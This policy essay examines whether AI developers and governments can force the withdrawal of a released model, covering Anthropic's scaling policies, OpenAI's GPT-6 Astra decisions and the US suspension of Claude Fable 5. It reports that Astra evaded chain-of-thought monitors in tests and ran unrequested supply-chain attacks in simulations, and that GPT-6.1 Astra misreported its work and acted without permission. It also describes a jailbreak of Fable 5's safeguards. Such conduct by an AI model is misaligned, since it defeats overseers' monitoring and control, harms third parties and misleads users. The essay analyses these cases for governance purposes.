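The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that the best plan today may no longer be the best choice when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened. They called such plans inconsistent. In one example, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams to protect them. But people know that the government will find the dams worthwhile once there are enough houses. They build, and the government protects them, although it would have done better if it had been unable to change its mind.

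A developer that promises to withdraw a dangerous model can face the same problem, because customers' doubts about the promise can make withdrawing the model worse than keeping it. In the earlier example of a released model with a 15% chance of serious harm, keeping it was worth −5 once only 90 of the harm was avoidable. If customers believe the promise, they keep a second model ready and lose only 2 from a withdrawal, so the developer should withdraw the model. Customers who expect the developer to back down don't prepare a backup and would lose 8, so the developer should keep the model.

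The promise also benefits the developer most before release, when it reassures customers, staff and governments. By the time the developer has to act on the promise, it already has their goodwill and stands to lose revenue by withdrawing the model. A written rule at least gives employees who favor withdrawal something to cite against colleagues who would rather wait.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped the research non-profit METR develop the idea of such frameworks in 2023, made the case for them in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He now works on Anthropic's framework. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explains that he expected companies to work hard to avoid the embarrassment of having a capability without the safeguard they had publicly tied to it, and that he never relied on the commitments being unbreakable.

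Karnofsky thinks this happened at Anthropic with jailbreaks that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Even moderate protection required engineers to build classifiers into the company's products, other staff to deal with false alarms and requests for exemptions, and cloud partners to run the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same level of protection without something like its framework, though he is unsure the result was worth the effort. He is assessing his own employer and a policy he helped to run, but the claim is modest and he admits failures elsewhere.

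When such a commitment works, the safeguard is ready in time and the developer has nothing to withdraw. The lack of withdrawals therefore doesn't prove that the commitments are empty. How developers act when a safeguard isn't ready is better evidence.

### The case for discretion

A rule works well only in situations its writers foresaw. Anthropic's 2023 framework required stronger safeguards for models that reached a certain level of ability to copy themselves and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company concluded that this level did not call for those safeguards, and decided to do more testing when a model reached it instead. The original rule might have forced the company to restrict a useful model for little benefit.

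The evidence may also leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite running a large randomised trial. He expects developers to spend a long time in this "grey zone". A rule that requires proof of either safety or danger would often lead to the wrong decision there.

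Karnofsky adds that people who find a rule unreasonable tend to follow its wording but ignore its purpose, and that burdensome rules with small benefits can turn people against safety work in general.

These are good reasons to be careful with rigid rules, but most of Karnofsky's examples concern pausing the development of new models or protecting weights from foreign governments, which could take years. A developer can suspend a hosted model for a few days and turn it back on if the alarm was false. A mistaken suspension does much less harm, so the case for a fixed rule is stronger when the rule triggers a short suspension than when it stops development.

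### What the frameworks require once a model is out

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies and found that nine included conditions for halting deployment plans. Halting a plan prevents the release of a new model but does not necessarily affect a model already in use.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, dealt with released models most directly. If a model needed safeguards that Anthropic could not provide immediately, the company would first try interim measures, such as blocking some answers or using a weaker model for risky subjects. If these were inadequate, it promised to "de-deploy the model" and replace it with one below the capability threshold. The model could return once Anthropic met the required standard. Anthropic never publicly invoked this commitment.

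Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has no such clause. Instead, every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that covers all its publicly released models and explains whether their benefits justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the framework, make the decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that rival models pose similar risks anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

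The reports give Anthropic a regular occasion to reconsider its models. Anthropic must also publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or when it determines that an internal model poses much greater risks than those it has already analysed. New evidence about a model already on sale does not require an extra analysis, even if outsiders find a serious fault. If they found one the week after a report, Anthropic could wait nearly six months to address it in the next report.

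OpenAI's framework sets "High" and "Critical" capability levels in areas such as cybersecurity. Under version 2, OpenAI deploys a High model only after sufficiently reducing the risk of severe harm, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. Google DeepMind relies on a safety case, a structured argument that a model's safeguards keep its risk acceptable. Under version 3.0 of its framework, the company can revise that argument in response to monitoring after release, and an internal body reviews any important revision.

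All three companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised that "in the extreme" they would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. The commitments don't settle whether "deploy" means only launching a model or also continuing to run it. If it includes both, every signatory has already promised to withdraw a model whose risks it can't keep below its thresholds.

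For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the table follows the provisions that METR quoted in December 2025.

| Framework | Trigger | Action on a released model | Who decides | Deadline | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | The model needs safeguards that Anthropic cannot yet provide | "De-deploy the model" and replace it | Anthropic; its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim measures | "Promptly" | Interim measures that give the same protection |
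| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | The regular Risk Report | Explain whether the benefits justify the risks; no required withdrawal | The same two officers; the board and Trust too if the case depends on marginal risk | Every three to six months | Anthropic may act sooner if it chooses |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | High or Critical capability without sufficient safeguards | "Do not deploy"; no separate rule on withdrawal | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by a safety group | None | The decision-maker can accept the remaining risk |
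| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | A material change to the safety case | Internal review; safeguards "may be updated" | "The appropriate governance function" | None | Google judges which risks are acceptable |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Risk above the company's own threshold, which it cannot reduce | Not to "deploy", which may include withdrawal | Each company | None | Each company sets its own thresholds |

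The frameworks also leave out many of the faults that have led to reversals. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so it did not cover the flattery that led OpenAI to roll back the GPT-4o update. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not for cyberattacks, the reason Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. A developer could follow its framework exactly and never have to consider withdrawing a model for the faults users are most likely to meet.

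### How Anthropic loosened its commitments

Anthropic's first framework committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

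Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost or whose work on AI research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly leads its competitors, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances.

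Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer stopped while others went on, the least careful developers would determine how fast the field moved, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky gives a more practical reason. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would cross thresholds at which the old policy, as generally understood, required protecting their weights from state-backed hackers. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's work almost as severely. The goal was too distant to motivate people as the earlier one on jailbreaks had. So the commitment helped to get the jailbreak protections built, but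 Anthropic changed it when it could not build the protections against state-backed hackers in time.

Both reasons are much stronger grounds for dropping the promise to pause development than for dropping the promise to withdraw a released model. A developer that suspends one model while it repairs a filter can keep training the next, so it need not fall behind. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days in June 2026, and Anthropic remained one of the leading developers. Anthropic could have kept the withdrawal promise and added an exception for cases where rivals offered an equally dangerous model.

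Critics of the change do not trust companies to do the right thing under pressure, and think vague policies leave more room for motivated reasoning. Karnofsky agrees that this concern is fair, but says companies can also bind themselves to rules that turn out to be bad for safety. He points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He accepts, though, that the company gave many people the impression of a firmer promise.

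Anthropic's earlier revisions give the critics some support. Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 the company completed a round of tests three days late and then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stronger security standard, it narrowed that standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, and that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, so a few insiders would add little to it. Both reasons are plausible. But if a developer relaxes its rules whenever they are about to become inconvenient, outsiders can't rely on them, even if each change is sensible by itself.

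Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, so that it is "hard to change good policies for bad reasons". However, outsiders often can't tell why a company changed its policy. Anthropic's board must approve changes in consultation with the Trust, but the company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Requiring Anthropic to wait a few months before loosening a rule would stop it from doing so in the middle of an argument about a particular model.

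### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI faced pressure to tighten its rules after it disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face. By 10 August it had halted some internal activities with a new model, Astra, because of the cyber threat the model might pose, according to a report on Rep. Lieu's website (2026). Later that month, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company would also revise its commitments.

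Version 2 of OpenAI's framework did not specify what safeguards a Critical model would need. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and that it would halt further development until it had specified those safeguards. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model to cross the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI at first gave only businesses access so that they could fix vulnerabilities.

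Halting some work in August was consistent with the commitment. But if OpenAI had not yet defined what counted as safe enough for a Critical model, it had to do so when it already had one to sell. Time inconsistency is most likely to affect a decision made at that point, and a developer can avoid it only by writing out the full condition beforehand.

### Why OpenAI released one Astra and withheld the next

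That September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and kept it available despite growing criticism, but withheld the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The two decisions are unusually easy to compare.

The criticism began with OpenAI's own disclosures. Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that OpenAI had found it could monitor Astra this way substantially less well than GPT-5.6. In its safety overview, OpenAI said that Astra could evade the monitors in tests, mostly when testers instructed it to, but that it had seen no evidence of the model hiding its reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. It also reported that Astra was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

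On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI's changes had made Astra "even less auditable and more prone to deception". Senator Chris Van Hollen sent his own letter the next day. According to TMTPost's Chinese-language report *美国参议员致信OpenAI*, he asked what risk standard OpenAI had used to approve the release, whether US government bodies had helped evaluate the model, and whether there had been further security incidents. He wanted a reply by 17 September. He wrote that OpenAI should immediately stop offering its models to the public if it could not show that they could be adequately monitored.

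Van Hollen was asking OpenAI to accept a conditional commitment after release. He set a deadline for the reply but did not say how to measure adequate monitorability, so OpenAI and its critics could disagree about whether the same test results met his condition. OpenAI could have answered by stating how often its monitors must catch misbehaviour and how often they caught Astra's.

OpenAI's known public reply did not address the demand to stop offering Astra. In a statement about the senators' inquiries, spokesperson Nate Evans called the Hugging Face incident a warning about increasingly capable AI, pointed to the company's detailed report on it, and said OpenAI was strengthening its security and alignment practices, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). By December 2026, no withdrawal of the model or direct answer to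 the demand had become public.

More evidence came out on 28 September. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked to, by tampering with software that others relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

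The same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was less prone to laziness than its predecessor but worse in two other ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI's Saachi Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and getting it to persist when a task becomes difficult.

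Different evidence could explain the two decisions. By OpenAI's overall measure, GPT-6 Astra kept to its restrictions better than its predecessor, while GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse at staying within its authority. A simple rule against releasing a model that behaved worse than its predecessor would have led OpenAI to release the first and withhold the second.

However, GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and in the institute's test it launched unrequested attacks more than four times as often. These findings are compatible with OpenAI's overall result, since a model can break fewer rules in general and more in one kind of task. But the decline in monitorability makes the overall result less reassuring, because reading a model's reasoning is one way to check whether it behaves well only when it expects someone to notice. OpenAI evidently gave its general measure more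 weight than these specific declines, and it has not explained why a decline in honesty should block a release when a decline in monitorability does not.

Safeguards explain more of the difference. The institute switched off classifiers that protect the public version, so customers should not expect a rate close to 29.2%. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults would be harder to filter, because a request to tidy an inbox looks harmless until the model deletes messages it should have asked about. Yet the attacks in the institute's test were also unrequested, so a filter that checked only for dangerous requests would have missed them too. The classifiers would have to recognise an attack from the model's actions. Repeating the test with the classifiers on would show whether they do, and the result would be far more useful than the published figure for deciding whether to keep the model.

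OpenAI may also have applied a more lenient standard to the released model. Some leniency is reasonable, because customers had begun to use GPT-6 Astra. The benefit of returning to GPT-5.6 Sol was also uncertain. A rollback would have cut unrequested attacks by more than three-quarters according to the institute's figures, but increased violations overall according to OpenAI's.

The timing makes it harder to tell how much OpenAI learned after release. The institute had tested an early version, so OpenAI may have known the result before it launched the model. If so, it had already judged the risk acceptable and learned nothing new from the publication. If it learned the result only in September, it should have reconsidered the release and published its reasons.

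Given the evidence and safeguards, OpenAI could have applied a single standard to both decisions, but it has published too little to confirm that it did. A clearer test would have come if OpenAI had launched GPT-6.1 Astra and discovered its faults a week later. With GPT-6 Astra still available as a replacement, reversing the release would have been little harder than withholding it. If OpenAI had kept the model available anyway, it would almost certainly have been applying a lower standard to released models.

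Neither decision shows that OpenAI's framework can force a withdrawal. Version 2 of the framework did not track honesty or staying within scope as risks, so OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for its behaviour, not for crossing a capability threshold. GPT-6 Astra did cross the framework's highest threshold, and OpenAI released it after judging its own safeguards sufficient.

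## Can a government order a model off the market?

A government can order a model off the market, but it may have to use a law written for another purpose. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The department relied on export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. The European Union has a law that expressly covers the withdrawal of AI models but, as far as is publicly known, has never used it to withdraw one.

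### How the United States stopped Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Fable 5 strong safeguards and released it to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only trusted Project Glasswing partners could use it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told officials the release date several times and that they had not objected. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites another person close to the company, who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

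Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak and told Anthropic about it. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies it with computing power. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and the officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

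Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1pm giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things. A senior official later blamed the company's "recklessness" for the order (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Wall Street Journal reported that President Trump had personally approved the restriction, according to Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

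Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic the order in a letter that afternoon. Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person", and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply (Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the main passage). The order covered even foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because American law treats giving them controlled technology as an export to their home country.

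Two days later, more than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions, iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported. Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, but talks had reached an impasse by 16 June. On 26 June the department let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for that model. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

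### What did the jailbreak show?

Anthropic has given the most detailed public account of the evidence. It says the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed no capability unique to its Mythos-class models and so added almost no risk.

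These results are persuasive about the examples in Amazon's report but less so about the jailbreak itself, which might also have worked on a much harder task that Fable 5 could do and Haiku 4.5 could not. Anthropic says the jailbreak reached only a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests, which its classifiers block as a precaution, and that dangerous requests stayed blocked. Anthropic could support this claim by trying the jailbreak on tasks that weaker models fail and publishing how often Fable 5 complied.

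The Commerce Department has published no technical account. Its letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, but did not explain how. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts thought highly of safeguards that the order treated as inadequate.

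Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps such discussions private. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) said it was unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or because the White House asked.

Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and gave the closest thing to an independent review. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, and that the model had done what defenders need AI models to do. However, Anthropic gave her the report, and nobody has published it for other experts to check. The public also hasn't seen the department's risk evaluation or what the other companies told officials. No public evidence shows that anyone used the jailbreak in an attack.

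The jailbreak may not have been the government's only concern. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, many of them overseas, and later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Worries about who had access would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since the jailbreak concerned only the safeguards on Fable 5.

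Some observers suspected a political motive for the June order. In February the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record supporting that label "slim". The earlier dispute doesn't show that the June order was retaliation. An official told Axios that the administration didn't consider other companies' models a national security threat because none exceeded the level set by Mythos. That explanation would have been easier to believe if the administration had published its evidence.

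### Was the order justified?

The case for the order begins with Anthropic's own warnings that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. Amazon, a major partner, then reported getting past those safeguards. Its warning was more credible because it stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. Officials could not immediately tell whether the jailbreak was narrow or broad. Suspending the model by mistake would leave customers without it for a while, but leaving it running by mistake might let attackers damage banks or power grids.

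The government also says it tried a milder remedy first. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or pull the model, and that it refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

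Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt almost every new release in the industry. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer can build. The offer to fix the problem was little use if the deadline was 90 minutes, because training and testing a new classifier takes much longer. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the people who were using it to repair important software.

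On the public evidence, suspending Fable 5 for a few days was defensible, but suspending it for 19 days was not. Anthropic told the government on the first day that weaker models could do the same things. Officials had access to those models and could have checked the claim over a weekend. Once they had confirmed it, they would have had little reason to keep Fable 5 offline while Anthropic improved a filter. Unpublished evidence could change this judgement, for instance if it showed that the jailbreak also worked on much harder tasks.

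Anthropic could have handled Friday better too. Fable 5 already passed risky requests to a weaker model, so the company might have offered to pass on every cybersecurity request until the two sides had studied the report together. That would have annoyed some customers for a few days, but far fewer than the number who lost the model altogether.

### The terms of Fable 5's return

Fable 5 returned with the new classifier, which blocks Amazon's jailbreak almost every time but also blocks more harmless requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days, some users complained that the model had become worse at programming and refused basic biology questions.

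Anthropic also promised that when a new model significantly advances abilities that matter to national security, the company will let designated government officials test the model and its safeguards before a broad release. It promised to notify the government quickly of serious jailbreaks, share its reports on attackers before publishing them, and provide computing power for government research. Lutnick wrote in his letter lifting the controls that the company had also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for future models (Reuters, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*). The department kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Deccan Herald, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*).

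Only the classifier addressed the jailbreak that prompted the order. Most of the other terms concerned models that did not yet exist, so the government used the suspension of one model to gain influence over later ones. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Congress has not created a licensing system, though this sounds like one. An executive order of 2 June only invited developers to share models with the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that voluntary process, so developers may reasonably doubt that it is voluntary.

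### Did export-control law allow the order?

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send one privately, without consulting the public or getting other departments' approval. It has used such letters fairly often to restrict semiconductor sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

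The letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

Both grounds apply only if using a model remotely counts as an export. Sending someone the weights probably would count, but Fable 5's users never received them. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* notes that the export-control bureau issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department does not already have it.

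The department could reply that giving someone access to a model transfers technology because the model can be distilled. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Skilled engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Rozenshtein suggests more narrowly that particular answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might be controlled technology. That would support blocking those answers, but the order covered the whole model, including ordinary uses such as help with spreadsheets.

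The order's scope is another weakness. The regulation on military intelligence covers a list of countries including China and Russia, but the order applied equally to users in Canada and France. The department might defend this as a precaution, since a Chinese agency could easily open an account through a third country, but it did not explain this in the letter.

Lawyers disagree about how serious these problems are. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the argument that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of technology they exist to govern. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal authority plausible. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". R Street Institute's *The Fable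 Fiasco* makes the practical objection that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. This objection is much stronger for open weights than for hosted models, because the developer's servers are a chokepoint, and Anthropic obeyed the order within five hours.

The courts have not settled the matter. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada who used Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The department lifted the controls a week later, removing most of the reason for the case. Such lawsuits are difficult anyway, because the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the ordinary law on challenging government agencies. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it can't win simply by showing that the evidence was weak.

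### What the European Union can order

The EU's AI Act defines two kinds of removal. "Withdrawal" means preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. "Recall" means getting a system back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service, or disabling it. Switching off Fable 5 for existing customers would therefore be a recall, even though nothing was physically returned.

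Both definitions refer to AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots. Article 93 extends the same remedies to general-purpose models, the models that such products run on. It allows the European Commission to ask a developer to comply with its duties under the act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer doesn't do so, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026.

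Before the Commission asks a developer to reduce a risk, Article 93 requires it to have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, roughly one that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The article does not repeat this condition for withdrawal or recall, although these are stronger measures, and requires only that they be "necessary and appropriate". In practice the Commission would probably need at least as much evidence for them, because EU law requires its actions to be proportionate and a court could annul an order that went further than necessary.

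A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to a risk. The Commission would normally begin by requesting documents. If these were not enough, it could test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then hold a "structured dialogue" in which the developer may offer to fix the problem, and the Commission can make that offer legally binding. The Commission must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it acts, but it can skip this step in an emergency. Afterwards the developer has two months to challenge the decision in the EU's General Court.

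If the Commission had received Amazon's report, it could have asked Anthropic for its test results and run the jailbreak on other models before deciding. This would have taken longer than an afternoon, but the Commission would have had to give reasons, and Anthropic would have known what it had to disprove.

As far as the public record shows, the Commission has not used Article 93 to restrict, withdraw or recall any model. The power is only months old, and a developer facing a formal request has a strong incentive to settle during the dialogue. An agreement to change a model might never become public.

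The EU also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Under the code of practice that many of them have signed, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. These reports could give the Commission the evidence it needs to act, but a jailbreak that has hurt nobody may not count as a serious incident.

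### American states and the courts

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. These incidents include a catastrophe caused by a model, injuries after someone steals a model's weights, and a model deceiving its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Amazon's jailbreak would not have qualified, because it caused no harm and involved no deception by the model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

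These laws give governments information but no power to remove a model. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to report an incident, but it can't use the reporting law to order the developer to stop offering a model, however alarming the report. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that brought the act much closer to California's law.

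A state that wants a model removed could instead ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. State attorneys general can seek one under consumer-protection laws, which ban unfair or deceptive business practices. Kentucky sued the chatbot company Character.AI under such a law in January 2026, alleging that its product harmed children. A judge can match the order to the harm, for example by barring minors from a chatbot while leaving it available to adults.

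The state can seek an injunction before a full trial. In California, if a law allows the government to seek an injunction and the government shows that it will probably win, courts presume that the danger to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can then argue that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm, and can also claim that the model's answers are protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept the speech claim at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, but higher courts have not yet resolved the question.

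Product-liability law pressures developers without ordering them to do anything. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, says a seller may have to warn customers about a danger it discovers after the sale. The duty applies if the danger is substantial, the seller can identify and reach the people at risk, those people probably don't know about the danger, and the risk is serious enough to justify the effort of warning them. A developer that hosts a model can easily meet the second condition because it can show every user a warning, but one that has published open weights often can't because it doesn't know who has them.

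The *Restatement* is much more cautious about recalls, making a seller liable for failing to recall a product only if a specific government order required the recall, or if the seller volunteered to do it and did it carelessly. California lets a jury find a manufacturer negligent if a reasonable manufacturer would have recalled the product. This matters to OpenAI because it faces many of the lawsuits over GPT-4o in California.

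These rules also assume that a product leaves the seller's control. A hosted model stays under the developer's control, and the developer supplies it again with every conversation. A court might decide that a developer that knows of a serious defect and keeps the service running is selling a defective product every day, rather than failing to recall an old one. This would give developers a stronger legal reason to withdraw a model, but the argument is untested.

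### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Before the AI Act, Italy used data-protection law to restrict ChatGPT. On 30 March 2023 its privacy regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. ChatGPT can't answer anyone without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked the service in Italy.

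The Garante only had to show that OpenAI appeared to be breaking the rules on personal data, not that ChatGPT was dangerous. It acted before hearing from the company, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic. But it published its reasons at once and its conditions for lifting the order within two weeks. OpenAI gave people more information and a way to object to the use of their data in training, and asked users to confirm their age. It restored ChatGPT on 28 April.

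OpenAI was also able to limit its shutdown to Italy, because an internet address shows roughly where someone is, though not their citizenship. But people can get around such a block. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing internet blocks increased.

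The Garante issued a similar order against the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 January 2025. It had asked what personal data DeepSeek's chatbot collected and where the company stored it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the regulator immediately restricted the service. The app had already disappeared from the Italian versions of Apple's and Google's app stores. But the order concerned how DeepSeek's service handled data, and Italians could still run the company's main models on their own computers or use them through other companies, because DeepSeek had published the weights.

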